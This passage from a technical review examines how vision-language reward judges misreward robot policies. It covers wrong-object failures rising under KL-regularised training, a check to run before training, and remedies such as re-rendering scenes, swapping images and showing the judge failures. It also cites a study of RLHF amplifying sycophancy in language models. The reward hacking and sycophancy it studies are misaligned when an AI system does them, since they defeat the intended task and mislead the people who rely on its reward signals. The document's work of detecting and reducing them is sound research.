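Robometer failed to match the instruction to the right drawer. Luo and colleagues rescored stored executions with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, so the model did respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", executions that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had used mismatched instructions in training, but these hadn't taught the model to tell one drawer from another.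 Luo and colleagues recommend training examples that show the same action on another object in the scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes such examples, which swap the object in the robot's grasp and keep the robot's pose unchanged.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

The joint rise follows from a standard result about training with a penalty for change. Let τ be a whole execution, p₀(τ) its probability under the starting policy, and r(τ) its total reward. Suppose training looks for the distribution p that maximises

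average reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) over executions drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and gives reward less influence.

The best distribution is

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

a result that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. To see why it holds, call this distribution p* and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β[log p*(τ) − log p₀(τ) + log Z]. As *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows for whole trajectories, substituting this into the objective leaves

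β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest when p equals p*.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of every execution by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. The share of an outcome, such as wrong-object failures, changes by the average of exp(r/β) for that outcome divided by the average for all executions. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the share is multiplied by about

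1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all executions)/β.

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if success scores higher.

On the drawer task, the judge's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes, and 0.32 for all executions. With β = 2, the share of wrong-object failures grows by a factor of about 1 + (0.61 − 0.32)/2 = 1.145, from 14.1 to 16.1 percent. Successes rise from 17.2 to about 20 percent. Other failures become rarer because their scores averaged about 0.18, below the overall average.

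Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts they tested, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

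To compare the formula with real training, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 executions until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, the reweighting predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For the second starting policy, the prediction was close for wrong-object failures (3.9 predicted, 3.8 measured) but too low for success (4.1 predicted, 8.4 measured).

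We shouldn't expect an exact match, because the training algorithm limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the starting policy. Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which reweighting can't do. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### When optimisation becomes strong

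As training continues, the average reward rises, and wrong-object failures have to compete with better executions. To illustrate this, suppose all executions with the same outcome receive that outcome's mean reward. For the second starting policy, these means were 0.70 for wrong-object failures, 0.63 for successes and 0.34 overall. The formula then gives these shares:

| | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
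|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| β = 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| β = 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At first, success and opening the wrong drawer both become more common under both policies. Under very strong optimisation, the outcome with the highest reward dominates, which is success for the first policy and opening the wrong drawer for the second. A team that stopped at β = 0.1 would see success rising in both cases, although further training would eliminate it under the second policy.

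Real scores vary within each outcome, so the result of strong optimisation depends on which executions score highest, not on the mean scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few extreme scores can reverse the direction predicted from the averages. In the experiment with the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 executions that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues saw wrong-object failures take over in a smaller experiment. Their policies turn random noise into movements. In this experiment, the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. In two drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 executions in the first and from 14 to 53 of 64 in the second, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. The average score Robometer gave more than doubled in both runs.

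### What a wrong-object failure competes with

Comparing an outcome with the average of all executions assumes that the policy can replace any kind of execution with any other. This was a reasonable approximation for the drawers but not for the cubes. The stacking policy had learned from demonstrations that put the target on the block half the time and the decoy the other half. It mostly picked a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

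Robometer's scores also depended on position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacks from the first position averaged 0.55 with the target and 0.52 with the decoy. Stacks from the second position averaged 0.73 and 0.67. The model scored the correct cube slightly higher in each position, but position made a larger difference.

Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the results for three placements. In one, the target was in the first position and the near-red decoy was in the second, which the judge preferred. They predicted more wrong-object stacks, and the rate of these stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. Training on true success in the same placement eliminated them.

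With the cubes swapped, the preferred position held the target. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18 percent to zero, and success reached 88 percent. In the third placement, the target was in the first position, and the decoy was near-red in half of the training executions and blue in the rest. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy much lower. The policy chose one position for both colours, so the combined scores favoured the target's position. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18 percent to zero, and success reached 84 percent.

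In these last two placements, wrong-object stacks still scored above the average of all executions. With the cubes swapped, for example, they averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all executions. The drawer rule would therefore have wrongly predicted an increase. Wrong-object stacks should have been compared with stacks of the target, which averaged 0.73, because the policy could replace one with the other. Anyone who uses the rule has to work out before training which behaviors the policy can substitute for each other, and a mistake there can reverse the prediction.

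### From whole executions to summed judgments of change

The derivation uses only the total reward r(τ) of each execution, regardless of how a judge arrives at it. For a change judge, the total is the sum of its answers over all the steps:

r(τ) = J(o₀, o₁) + J(o₁, o₂) + … + J(o_T₋₁, o_T).

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the exponential formula with such a sum of step rewards in the exponent. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a change judge makes wrong-object failures more frequent when their summed credit exceeds that of competing executions. Luo and colleagues didn't test this on a change judge.

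Suppose a judge gives 0.3 each for grasping a cup, carrying it and putting it on the shelf. At the start, 20 percent of executions succeed and score 0.9, 10 percent do the same with the wrong cup, and 70 percent fail early and score 0.2. If the judge gives the wrong cup the same credit, those executions also score 0.9, far above the average of 0.41.

Suppose the judge detects the wrong cup at the shelf and gives no credit for the last step. The wrong cup still earns 0.6, and the average is 0.38, so the failure still becomes more frequent under weak optimisation. To make it less frequent, the judge would have to deduct some of the earlier credit. A score of −0.3 for the last step would bring the total to 0.3, below the new average of 0.35. A change judge can therefore recognise the final mistake and still reinforce it through the credit for the earlier steps.

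The inference has limits. Levine shows that the formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. If a cup sometimes slips by chance, the policy can't choose only the executions in which it doesn't. With discounting, the total also has to give later rewards less weight. And if a judge rewards loops, a policy may discover a loop that none of its early executions contained, so the problem wouldn't show up in their totals.

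The closest experimental evidence comes from Robometer's published training recipe, which adds up rewards over the steps of an execution. Each step subtracts 1 from the total and adds the model's estimate of progress, between 0 and 1, until the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In recordings from the smaller drawer experiment, this success test accepted 89 percent of wrong-object failures and 73 percent of real successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier on average, so they received fewer penalties. Policies trained on the total gained 5.7 points in success and 11.1 points in wrong-object failures. Robometer scores states rather than changes, so this result supports only the part of the argument about summed rewards.

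### A check before training

The starting policy's executions are enough to test a reward for this problem. Luo and colleagues run that policy once, label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the judge. They flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with, which are all executions for the drawers and stacks of the target for the cubes.

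| Task and reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for comparison | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% to 20% |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% to 69% |
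| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% to 0% |

Luo and colleagues made all of these predictions before training, except the two for the drawer experiments that used Robometer's final success score. The size of the gap doesn't predict the size of the increase. The second policy had one of the largest gaps but the smallest increase.

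The check needs 120 to 512 executions, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. In a simulator, the labels can come from the recorded positions of objects, but on a physical robot, a person has to watch the videos. When Luo and colleagues applied the check to 120 real trials of the starting policy, the results also showed a warning sign. Robometer averaged 0.59 on wrong-object failures, 0.34 on successes and 0.10 overall. Only ten trials were wrong-object failures, so the exact averages are uncertain.

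Someone also has to define the failure in advance. A team that checks only whether the judge credits the wrong drawer won't notice that the judge overrates a gripper in front of the handle. And if the starting policy never makes a particular mistake, the team will have no examples of it to score, though the policy may still learn it during training.

If the check has given a warning, stopping training earlier doesn't solve the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of training, 2.0 after half, 2.7 after three quarters and 3.8 at the end. Success rose over the same period, so stopping earlier reduces the benefit as well as the harm.

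### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' repair changes the images the judge receives. After each execution, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its initial position, and renders the scene again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers as they were at the start, so the wrong movement earns no credit.

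This lowered the average score for wrong-object failures on the starting policy's drawer executions from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61. Because 0.19 was below the new overall average of 0.27, the check predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with true completion.

In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the large increase, the three runs with the repaired reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for Robometer. Success rates were nearly equal, at 18.3 percent for the repaired reward and 17.5 percent for Robometer.

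The repair depends on moving objects back. Rendering the images again without doing so still left 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 test executions. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 millimetre. It failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also moved another drawer that far, and so would have earned no reward. After training with this rule, only 25 of 512 executions succeeded.

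The repair doesn't need labels for individual executions, but it does need a list of the objects that the instruction names and a simulator that can restore and change past states. Past states can't be restored and changed in a camera recording of a real table. The repair also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot opens the right drawer and knocks over a glass, the new images show the glass standing, so the robot can still earn full reward. The repair doesn't correct errors about the named object itself, either. A gripper in front of the right cup, or the right cup held just above the shelf, would look the same after the reset as before it.

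## How can wrong credit be detected and reduced?

Luo and colleagues' repair requires a simulator. On a real table, a team has only its camera images. The team can still test the judge, give it more evidence, define success more precisely, show it examples of failure, or let it return no answer.

### Swapping or reversing the images

If a change judge receives the same two pictures in the opposite order, its verdict should flip. A team can check this without any labels. Suppose the judge's answer is the difference between its scores S for the two pictures, plus a constant preference b for whichever comes second:

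J(o, o′) = S(o′) − S(o) + b
J(o′, o) = S(o) − S(o′) + b.

Half the sum of the two answers is the order preference b, and half their difference is S(o′) − S(o), the judgment without that preference. If the answers are +0.3 in the normal order and +0.1 in the swapped order, b is 0.2 and the remaining judgment is 0.1, so two thirds of the original credit came from the order of the pictures.

If a judge answers only "closer" or "further", the team can show it each pair of images in both orders and withhold the reward unless the answer reverses. For Robo-Dopamine, the check should require only the sign of the score to flip, not the size to match, because Robo-Dopamine measures forward and backward hops against different distances. Checking both orders doubles the number of queries.

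A judge that misjudges depth can still pass the swap test. In the earlier example, the image distance falls from 50 to 14 pixels while the real distance triples. A judge that goes by image distance answers +36 for this step and −36 when the pictures are swapped. These answers are consistent but wrong. The error is in S, and swapping reveals only errors that depend on the order of the pictures. A judge that overlooks the colour of the cup can pass for the same reason.

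Reversing a whole clip exposes a different shortcut: judging progress by the clip's length or its place in the recording instead of the motion. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed VLMs clips from RoboPulse++ and asked whether the task moved toward its goal or away from it. In their sample, 97 of the 120 clips that moved toward the goal came from the start of a recording, compared with 3 of the 120 that moved away. Clip length was also related to the right answer, so a model could do well using these cues alone.

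Zhao and Yang counted a judge's correct answer of "falling" only if it also answered "rising" when shown the frames in reverse. Reversal doesn't change a clip's length, so a judge that guesses from length gives the same answer twice and fails. They confirmed this with a scripted judge that guessed from length. Failing the test is less conclusive for a real judge, because a reversed clip can show something impossible, such as a cup rising from the floor into a gripper.

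To find depth errors, a team needs to test the judge on steps with known distances to the target. It could place the gripper at measured points along the camera's line of sight through the target, each further from the target than the last. If the task is only to reach the target, every step the judge approves receives wrong credit.

### More views and more reference points

A second viewpoint helped in the FetchReach experiment, where a state judge provided the reward. To measure how extra cameras affect a change judge, Tan and colleagues recorded 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The verdict was success if Robo-Dopamine's running total of progress ended above 0.8 and averaged more than 0.6 over the last third of the attempt.

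With one view, the 8-billion-parameter version classified 151 attempts correctly, as many as GPT-5. With several views it classified 167 correctly, so its errors fell from 29 to 13. Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra views helping when one view is blocked, for example when the robot's hand covers the block it is stacking. But the test measured verdicts on whole attempts, in which mistakes about single steps can cancel out. Tan and colleagues didn't compare policies trained with one view to policies trained with several.

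The judge takes a lot of computing power to build. Training on 128 H100 processors took about 8 days for the smaller version and 14 for the larger one. Tan and colleagues also say that slow answers from the judge can delay a policy's training.

Robo-Dopamine's direct comparisons with the start and the goal limit drift, but a policy can still reach situations that the judge's training data never covered. Tan and colleagues observed that the two direct estimates tend to disagree there, so they added an optional consistency check.

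Let F be the progress estimated from the start, B the progress estimated from the goal, and M their average. The check computes a weight

w = exp(−α (|B − F| / M)²),

where α sets how strongly disagreement counts. (A tiny constant added to M prevents division by zero.) If Φ is the previous total and δ the progress from the latest hop, the new total is

Φ + (w/2)(M − Φ + δ).

When w is close to zero, the total hardly moves. When w is 1, it moves by half of what the two kinds of evidence suggest together. With α = 20, the value in the simulated experiments, the weights are:

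| Estimate from the start | Estimate from the goal | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | practically 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |

Early in the task, a disagreement of 0.1 stops the update, but near the end the same disagreement reduces it by only about a fifth. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance most important at the beginning. However, the check is therefore weakest near the end, when a false completion would earn the bonus.

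The check also can't detect an error that both estimates share. If a false grasp makes both estimates 0.96, the weight is 1, and the total passes 0.95 in seven steps, compared with five for the plain average. If the robot drops the cup and the estimates disagree about the result, the low weight can hold the total near its old value, so the robot keeps credit it should lose. The published ablation removes the averaging but not this check, so how much the check helps is unknown.

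### Stating what success looks like

In D&A, a VLM describes a video without seeing the task. It also writes down what success looks like before it scores the video. In tests by Memmel and colleagues, D&A ranked attempts better than a plain prompt did.

Memmel and colleagues didn't compare D&A with a judge that receives two images. The closest method they tested was GVL, which shows a VLM the frames of a video in random order and asks it to estimate the progress in each. Both methods used Gemini 3 Flash on 54 new videos, half of them failures, with tasks such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. D&A's ranking score was 0.67 and GVL's was 0.27. The same model scored 0.44 when given the video and the task with a plain prompt, so shuffling the frames made the ranking worse and the written standard improved it.

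D&A is a state judge, but the difference between two of its scores can serve as a judgment of change. Memmel and colleagues used this to select training data for a robot that had to pull a named book from a shelf. In 100 of the 150 demonstrations, the robot first did something unhelpful, such as nudging or pulling out other books. The researchers kept the 35 percent of short action sequences with the largest rise in D&A's score. When the resulting policy succeeded, it took 19 seconds on average, compared with 29 for a policy trained on all the data. These policies learned by copying recordings, so they had no opportunity to exploit the judge.

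The method needs the whole video, so rewards arrive only after the attempt. To save time and money, D&A typically scores about eight frames and fills in the values between them. In a 40-second attempt, those frames are almost 6 seconds apart. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again between two of them, the scores may show neither event.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, don't use the VLM to measure progress at all, because they argue that VLMs are better at deciding whether a task is finished. Their method, VLMeg, adapts a video generator to the task using three to five expert videos. The generator then produces a video of the task succeeding from the robot's actual starting picture. A small network then compares each new camera picture with the last part of that video. If none reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt earns no success reward.

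Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar picture, the starting picture and the final generated frame, and outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. VLMeg is therefore a state judge with reference pictures. In a test on closing a tap, the reference pictures raised the VLM's accuracy from 42 to 100 percent.

The choice of picture also affected the VLM's accuracy. It made no mistakes when the arm was near an expert's position. When the arm was far from that position, the VLM recognised 20 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the failures. It was therefore equally likely to answer "complete" whether or not the task was complete, so its answers gave no information about completion.

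Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared VLMeg with the change judges VLAC and Robo-Dopamine on 12 simulated tasks, using policies trained from scratch. Policies trained with VLMeg did better on all 12 tasks, most clearly on those that require precise contact. Adapting Robo-Dopamine with the same expert videos helped on some tasks, but it still did much worse than VLMeg. Training for 300,000 steps took 6.6 hours with VLMeg and 5.5 hours with Robo-Dopamine.

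This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching from scoring progress to detecting success, because VLMeg also gives a bonus at every step for resembling the generated video, which the other judges didn't. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that the bonus alone can highly reward a policy for copying the arm's movements without moving the object. Adding the VLM's verdict on success improved learning, which is evidence that success detection can counteract credit for such movements. But the verdict alone came too rarely for efficient learning, so the method still needs the bonus.

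VLMeg's selection rule probably creates errors of its own. It sends the VLM only the picture that most resembles success, so the VLM may have to judge the attempt from a state that merely looks like success, taken from any point in the attempt. If the robot closes a drawer and later reopens it, the selected picture may still show the drawer closed. The whole attempt would then earn the success reward even though the drawer ended up open.

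### Showing the judge real failures

Researchers usually discard recordings of failures. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this makes judges give too much credit. They tested Robo-Dopamine and two state judges, GVL and ReWiND, on real attempts that people had scored. For simple pick-and-place tasks, each judge's summed rewards ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72 to 77 percent of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to 52 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50.

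In one recording, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges kept giving high rewards. Their rewards reflected the visible progress but not the instruction to avoid the bowl.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions alone hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, where the failures were easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10 percent only when the prompt also showed how the reward should change during a failure.

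Nobody had labelled the failures moment by moment, so Tian and colleagues produced these reward curves with GVL itself. They had it score the same pair of attempts ten times, kept a result that agreed with the human preference, and used the score curve for the worse attempt as the example. This takes little extra work once human preferences exist, but the failure examples came from the tasks under test, so the gain on an unfamiliar task may be smaller. The study also measured the ranking of whole attempts and didn't train a policy.

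Tian and colleagues argue that people can recognise these failures without touch, force or sound, so judges that lack those signals might still learn to recognise them from more videos of failures. This argument is convincing for the lid and the bowl, but it doesn't address misjudging depth, which people also did in OpenAI's grasping experiment.

Event2Reward uses failures to train the judge, and its labels say when progress was lost. Suppose p is the estimated progress while a cup lies on the table after a fall, and a and r are the estimates before the fall and after the recovery. Nie and colleagues add the penalty

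max(0, p − min(a, r) + m)²,

where m is the margin by which the fallen state should score lower. If a is 0.60, r is 0.65, p is 0.70 and m is 0.10, the penalty is 0.04. It disappears once p falls to 0.50. Other penalties apply when the score rises during a stall or after the robot has stopped making progress.

Nie and colleagues also tried giving the judge only labels showing which of two whole attempts was better. With the same additional recordings, policies did no better than with time labels alone. They averaged 19.4 percent success over the course of learning, compared with 36.7 percent when setbacks were labelled. A preference between attempts doesn't identify the step where the robot lost progress, and a failed attempt can contain many useful steps.

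They also compared Event2Reward with Robo-Dopamine, a change judge, on 40 simulated tasks in four groups. All the policies received the simulator's reward for completing the task, and most also received shaping from a judge:

| Group of tasks | No judge | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 37% | 37% | 34% | 47% |
| Object | 47% | 58% | 61% | 72% |
| Goal | 66% | 64% | 56% | 76% |
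| Long tasks | 27% | 32% | 41% | 55% |

On two of the four groups, the other judges gave no benefit or lowered the success rate, even though the completion reward was correct. The comparison is uneven because Robo-Dopamine adapted to each task from one demonstration, while Event2Reward and Robometer each had an average of 20 recordings per task.

The labels require a lot of work at first. Nie and colleagues started with about 100,000 recordings and kept some of them, which both GPT-5.6 Sol and people annotated. In one large subset, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event in 88 percent of recordings, and a third party reviewed the disagreements. Adapting the judge to a new real-world task takes much less labelling, about a minute for five flawed attempts.

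A team may not need the large collection to get most of the benefit. On the Object tasks, skipping the training stage that used it lowered success only from 72 to 70 percent. With four recordings per task instead of 20, skipping that stage lowered success from 67 to 64 percent.

Even with this training, the judge gets many setbacks wrong. The method also depends on annotators seeing the setback. Nie and colleagues use only comparisons that the images support, so a setback hidden by the camera angle adds nothing to training.

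### Letting the judge decline

Many judges have to give a verdict even when the picture doesn't contain the answer. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a state judge that can answer "N/A" instead of estimating progress as a percentage. It receives a demonstration, as pictures or written steps, and one picture of the current situation.

Unanswerable cases were created by editing either the demonstration or the current picture so that the two no longer matched. In tests, the trained model recognised these cases at or near the highest rate of all the models. Most of the models gave a percentage anyway. The trained model's "N/A" means that the picture doesn't belong to the demonstrated task, so it could help detect a wrong object if the mismatch resembles those in training.

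Letting the model refuse doesn't help when depth is ambiguous. A gripper in front of the cup looks like the grasp in the demonstration, so the model has no reason to refuse. The tests also didn't cover views blocked by the arm or pairs of pictures in which the camera had moved.

The model also wrongly rejected 7.9 percent of the pictures it could have assessed. That rate was 0.1 percent when the picture and the demonstration came from the same viewpoint but 11.7 percent when the viewpoints differed, so a team that added a second camera could lose many useful judgments. A high detection rate alone is not enough to recommend a model. InternVL3.5-38B, a general-purpose model, was relatively good at spotting unanswerable cases but rejected 38 percent of the answerable ones.

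The reward program also needs a rule for what reward to give when the judge refuses to score a change. Robo-Dopamine's prompt instructs the judge to answer 0 percent when the evidence is inconclusive, the same answer it gives when nothing has changed. This withholds both credit for progress and penalties for losses that nobody can see. A policy could therefore benefit from dropping the cup out of view behind the robot's arm and ending the attempt there. Zhang, Qian and colleagues suggest using their model's estimates as rewards but didn't train a policy with them.

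### Which remedies address which errors

The table includes three remedies from earlier sections: a second viewpoint, re-rendered images and potential-based shaping. "Shown" means that an experiment found better judgments or policies, sometimes on a single task. The last column lists plausible remedies whose effect on that error nobody measured in the studies discussed so far.

| Source of wrong credit | Shown to reduce it | Untested |
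|---|---|---|
| Depth along the line of sight | Second viewpoint (state judge) | Written criterion, success detection, failure examples, abstention |
| Camera motion | None | All of the remedies above |
| Blocked view | Several synchronised views (change judge) | Success detection, abstention |
| Wrong object | Description before scoring, re-rendered images (both state judges) | Success detection, labelled setbacks, abstention during training |
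| Right motion without the effect | Success detection with reference pictures (state judge) | Labelled setbacks, abstention |
| Setbacks and lost achievements | Labelled setbacks (state judge) | Written criterion, success detection, consistency check |
| Preference for the second image | None, though swapping detects it | Training a policy on answers corrected by swapping |
| Drift in a chained total | Comparisons with start and goal (change judge) | Consistency check |
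| Reward for going back and forth | Potential-based shaping (exact distances, no visual judge) | Swapping the images at every step |
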